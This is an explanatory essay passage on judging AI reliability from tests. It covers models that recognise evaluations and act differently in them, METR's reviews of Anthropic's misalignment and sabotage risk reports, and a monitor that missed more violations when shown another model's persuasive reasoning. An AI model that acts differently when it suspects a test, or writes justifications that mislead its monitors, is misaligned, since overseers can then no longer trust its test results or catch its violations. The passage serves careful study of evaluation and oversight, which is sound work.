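Under the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who can justify more confidence in a system before testing it needs fewer failure-free trials. Explanations are one possible source of that confidence, and they are most convincing when the model is simple enough to read. For instance, if the weight for lactate in Epic's first sepsis program is positive, a higher lactate raises the score even for types of patient that the tests didn't cover. An assessor who reads the weights can therefore rule out some kinds of failure.

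Someone evaluating an opaque model has to consider how often the explanation method misses a problem. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that the model is free of misleading cues, and the method then finds none. Her confidence should rise by an amount that depends on the method's record.

| Share of flawed models the method flags | Share of sound models it wrongly flags | Her confidence after a clean result |
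|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 82% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

In the last row, the clean result is no evidence that the model is sound, because the method gives it equally often for sound and flawed models. The experiments with planted cues suggest that current methods belong near the bottom of the table when nobody knows what the cue might be, though they may do much better when somebody already suspects a particular cue.

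Being 95% confident that a model has no misleading cues does not justify 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, because it can fail for many other reasons, such as noisy measurements or too few examples of a rare disease. Dong and colleagues note that an earlier Bayesian method for self-driving cars did not specify where its prior knowledge should come from. They derive it from the operational profile and local robustness. The result is already a probability, so the assessor does not have to turn a description into a number.

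### Models that recognise tests

A record of good behaviour in tests supports a claim about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. The sepsis program cannot distinguish a test from a real patient, but many language models can detect signs that a situation is artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Infobae describes a study that OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether models respect warnings with how they behaved in roughly similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Every model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in more than half of the test runs, but in fewer than a quarter of the real cases. Britain's AI Security Institute found an even higher rate for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it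 might be in an alignment evaluation in nearly all cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model's written reasoning can greatly weaken a statistical claim about its reliability if it shows that the model suspected it was being tested. If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a harmful action, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. Suppose its reasoning mentions a possible test in 95% of those runs, and it might have acted differently otherwise. Only the other 500 runs are then informative about how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the bound rises to 0.6%. Even fewer runs may be informative, since a model might register that it is in a test without writing this down.

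Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by at least ten percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that models will behave better when they detect a test. The result seems to have depended on what the model inferred about the test's purpose. Runs in which the written reasoning correctly identified the purpose succeeded nearly three times as often as those in which it assumed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that the test and real cases match only approximately and that six models are few. But if a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is, a fixed discount cannot correct the result.

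In the study, the success rates alone would have shown that the test was misleading, but the models' written reasoning also suggested why.

Making tests more realistic may help only temporarily. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae. Models can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. A test can therefore become less informative over the years without anyone changing it.

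### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some of the most careful assessments of this problem come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. Its concern is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the tests behind this conclusion. METR expected that models could recognise the tests' artificial scenarios, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more.

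METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was also reluctant to rely on the record of the previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, because the changes in scale and training might have been large enough to matter.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument about later models. It covers three types of catastrophic risk, and the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the misalignment section as the most formal. Anthropic argues that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its reasons include its experience with earlier models, how it trained the new ones and the results of its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

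In October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

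The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

An argument from limited capabilities won't hold for long, because developers are working to remove the limits. It could be correct about the models of July 2026 and give no reassurance about those of 2028. Arguments from a model's motives or from good safeguards might hold for longer, but METR found them less convincing.

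### Why look inside the model, and why this is not yet enough

If a model recognises most tests, running more of the same tests adds little evidence of its reliability. Evidence about its internal workings could help make the test results usable again, even without a full explanation of how the model works. If testers could reliably detect an internal signal that the model was treating a situation as a test, they could count only the runs without that signal, or suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

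The alternative is to rely on behaviour in real use. The conditions are genuine, and this evidence raised METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6, although models sometimes suspect a test even in real use. But this approach exposes real people to the failures, and situations in which a model could do severe harm may be so rare that years of ordinary use contain none. Evidence from inside a model would be especially valuable for these situations, because waiting to observe a failure would mean allowing the harm to happen.

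Current tools can supply some of this evidence, as the translations of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity did, but not yet reliably. Other sources of evidence are getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They report that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

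Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, as a persuasive explanation can for a human reader. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments that Exame mentions, written reasoning helped monitors catch problems they missed from the actions alone, so the result may not hold for other monitors or tasks.

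Researchers disagree about how to measure whether written reasoning is faithful. The usual test checks whether the reasoning mentions a hint given to the model, but Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can influence a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful on other measures.

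To use any of these tools in a reliability claim, an assessor would need to know how often it misses real problems. Researchers can plant problems in a model and count how many the tool finds, as Adebayo and colleagues did with misleading cues. But problems that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case this test would make the tool look better than it is.
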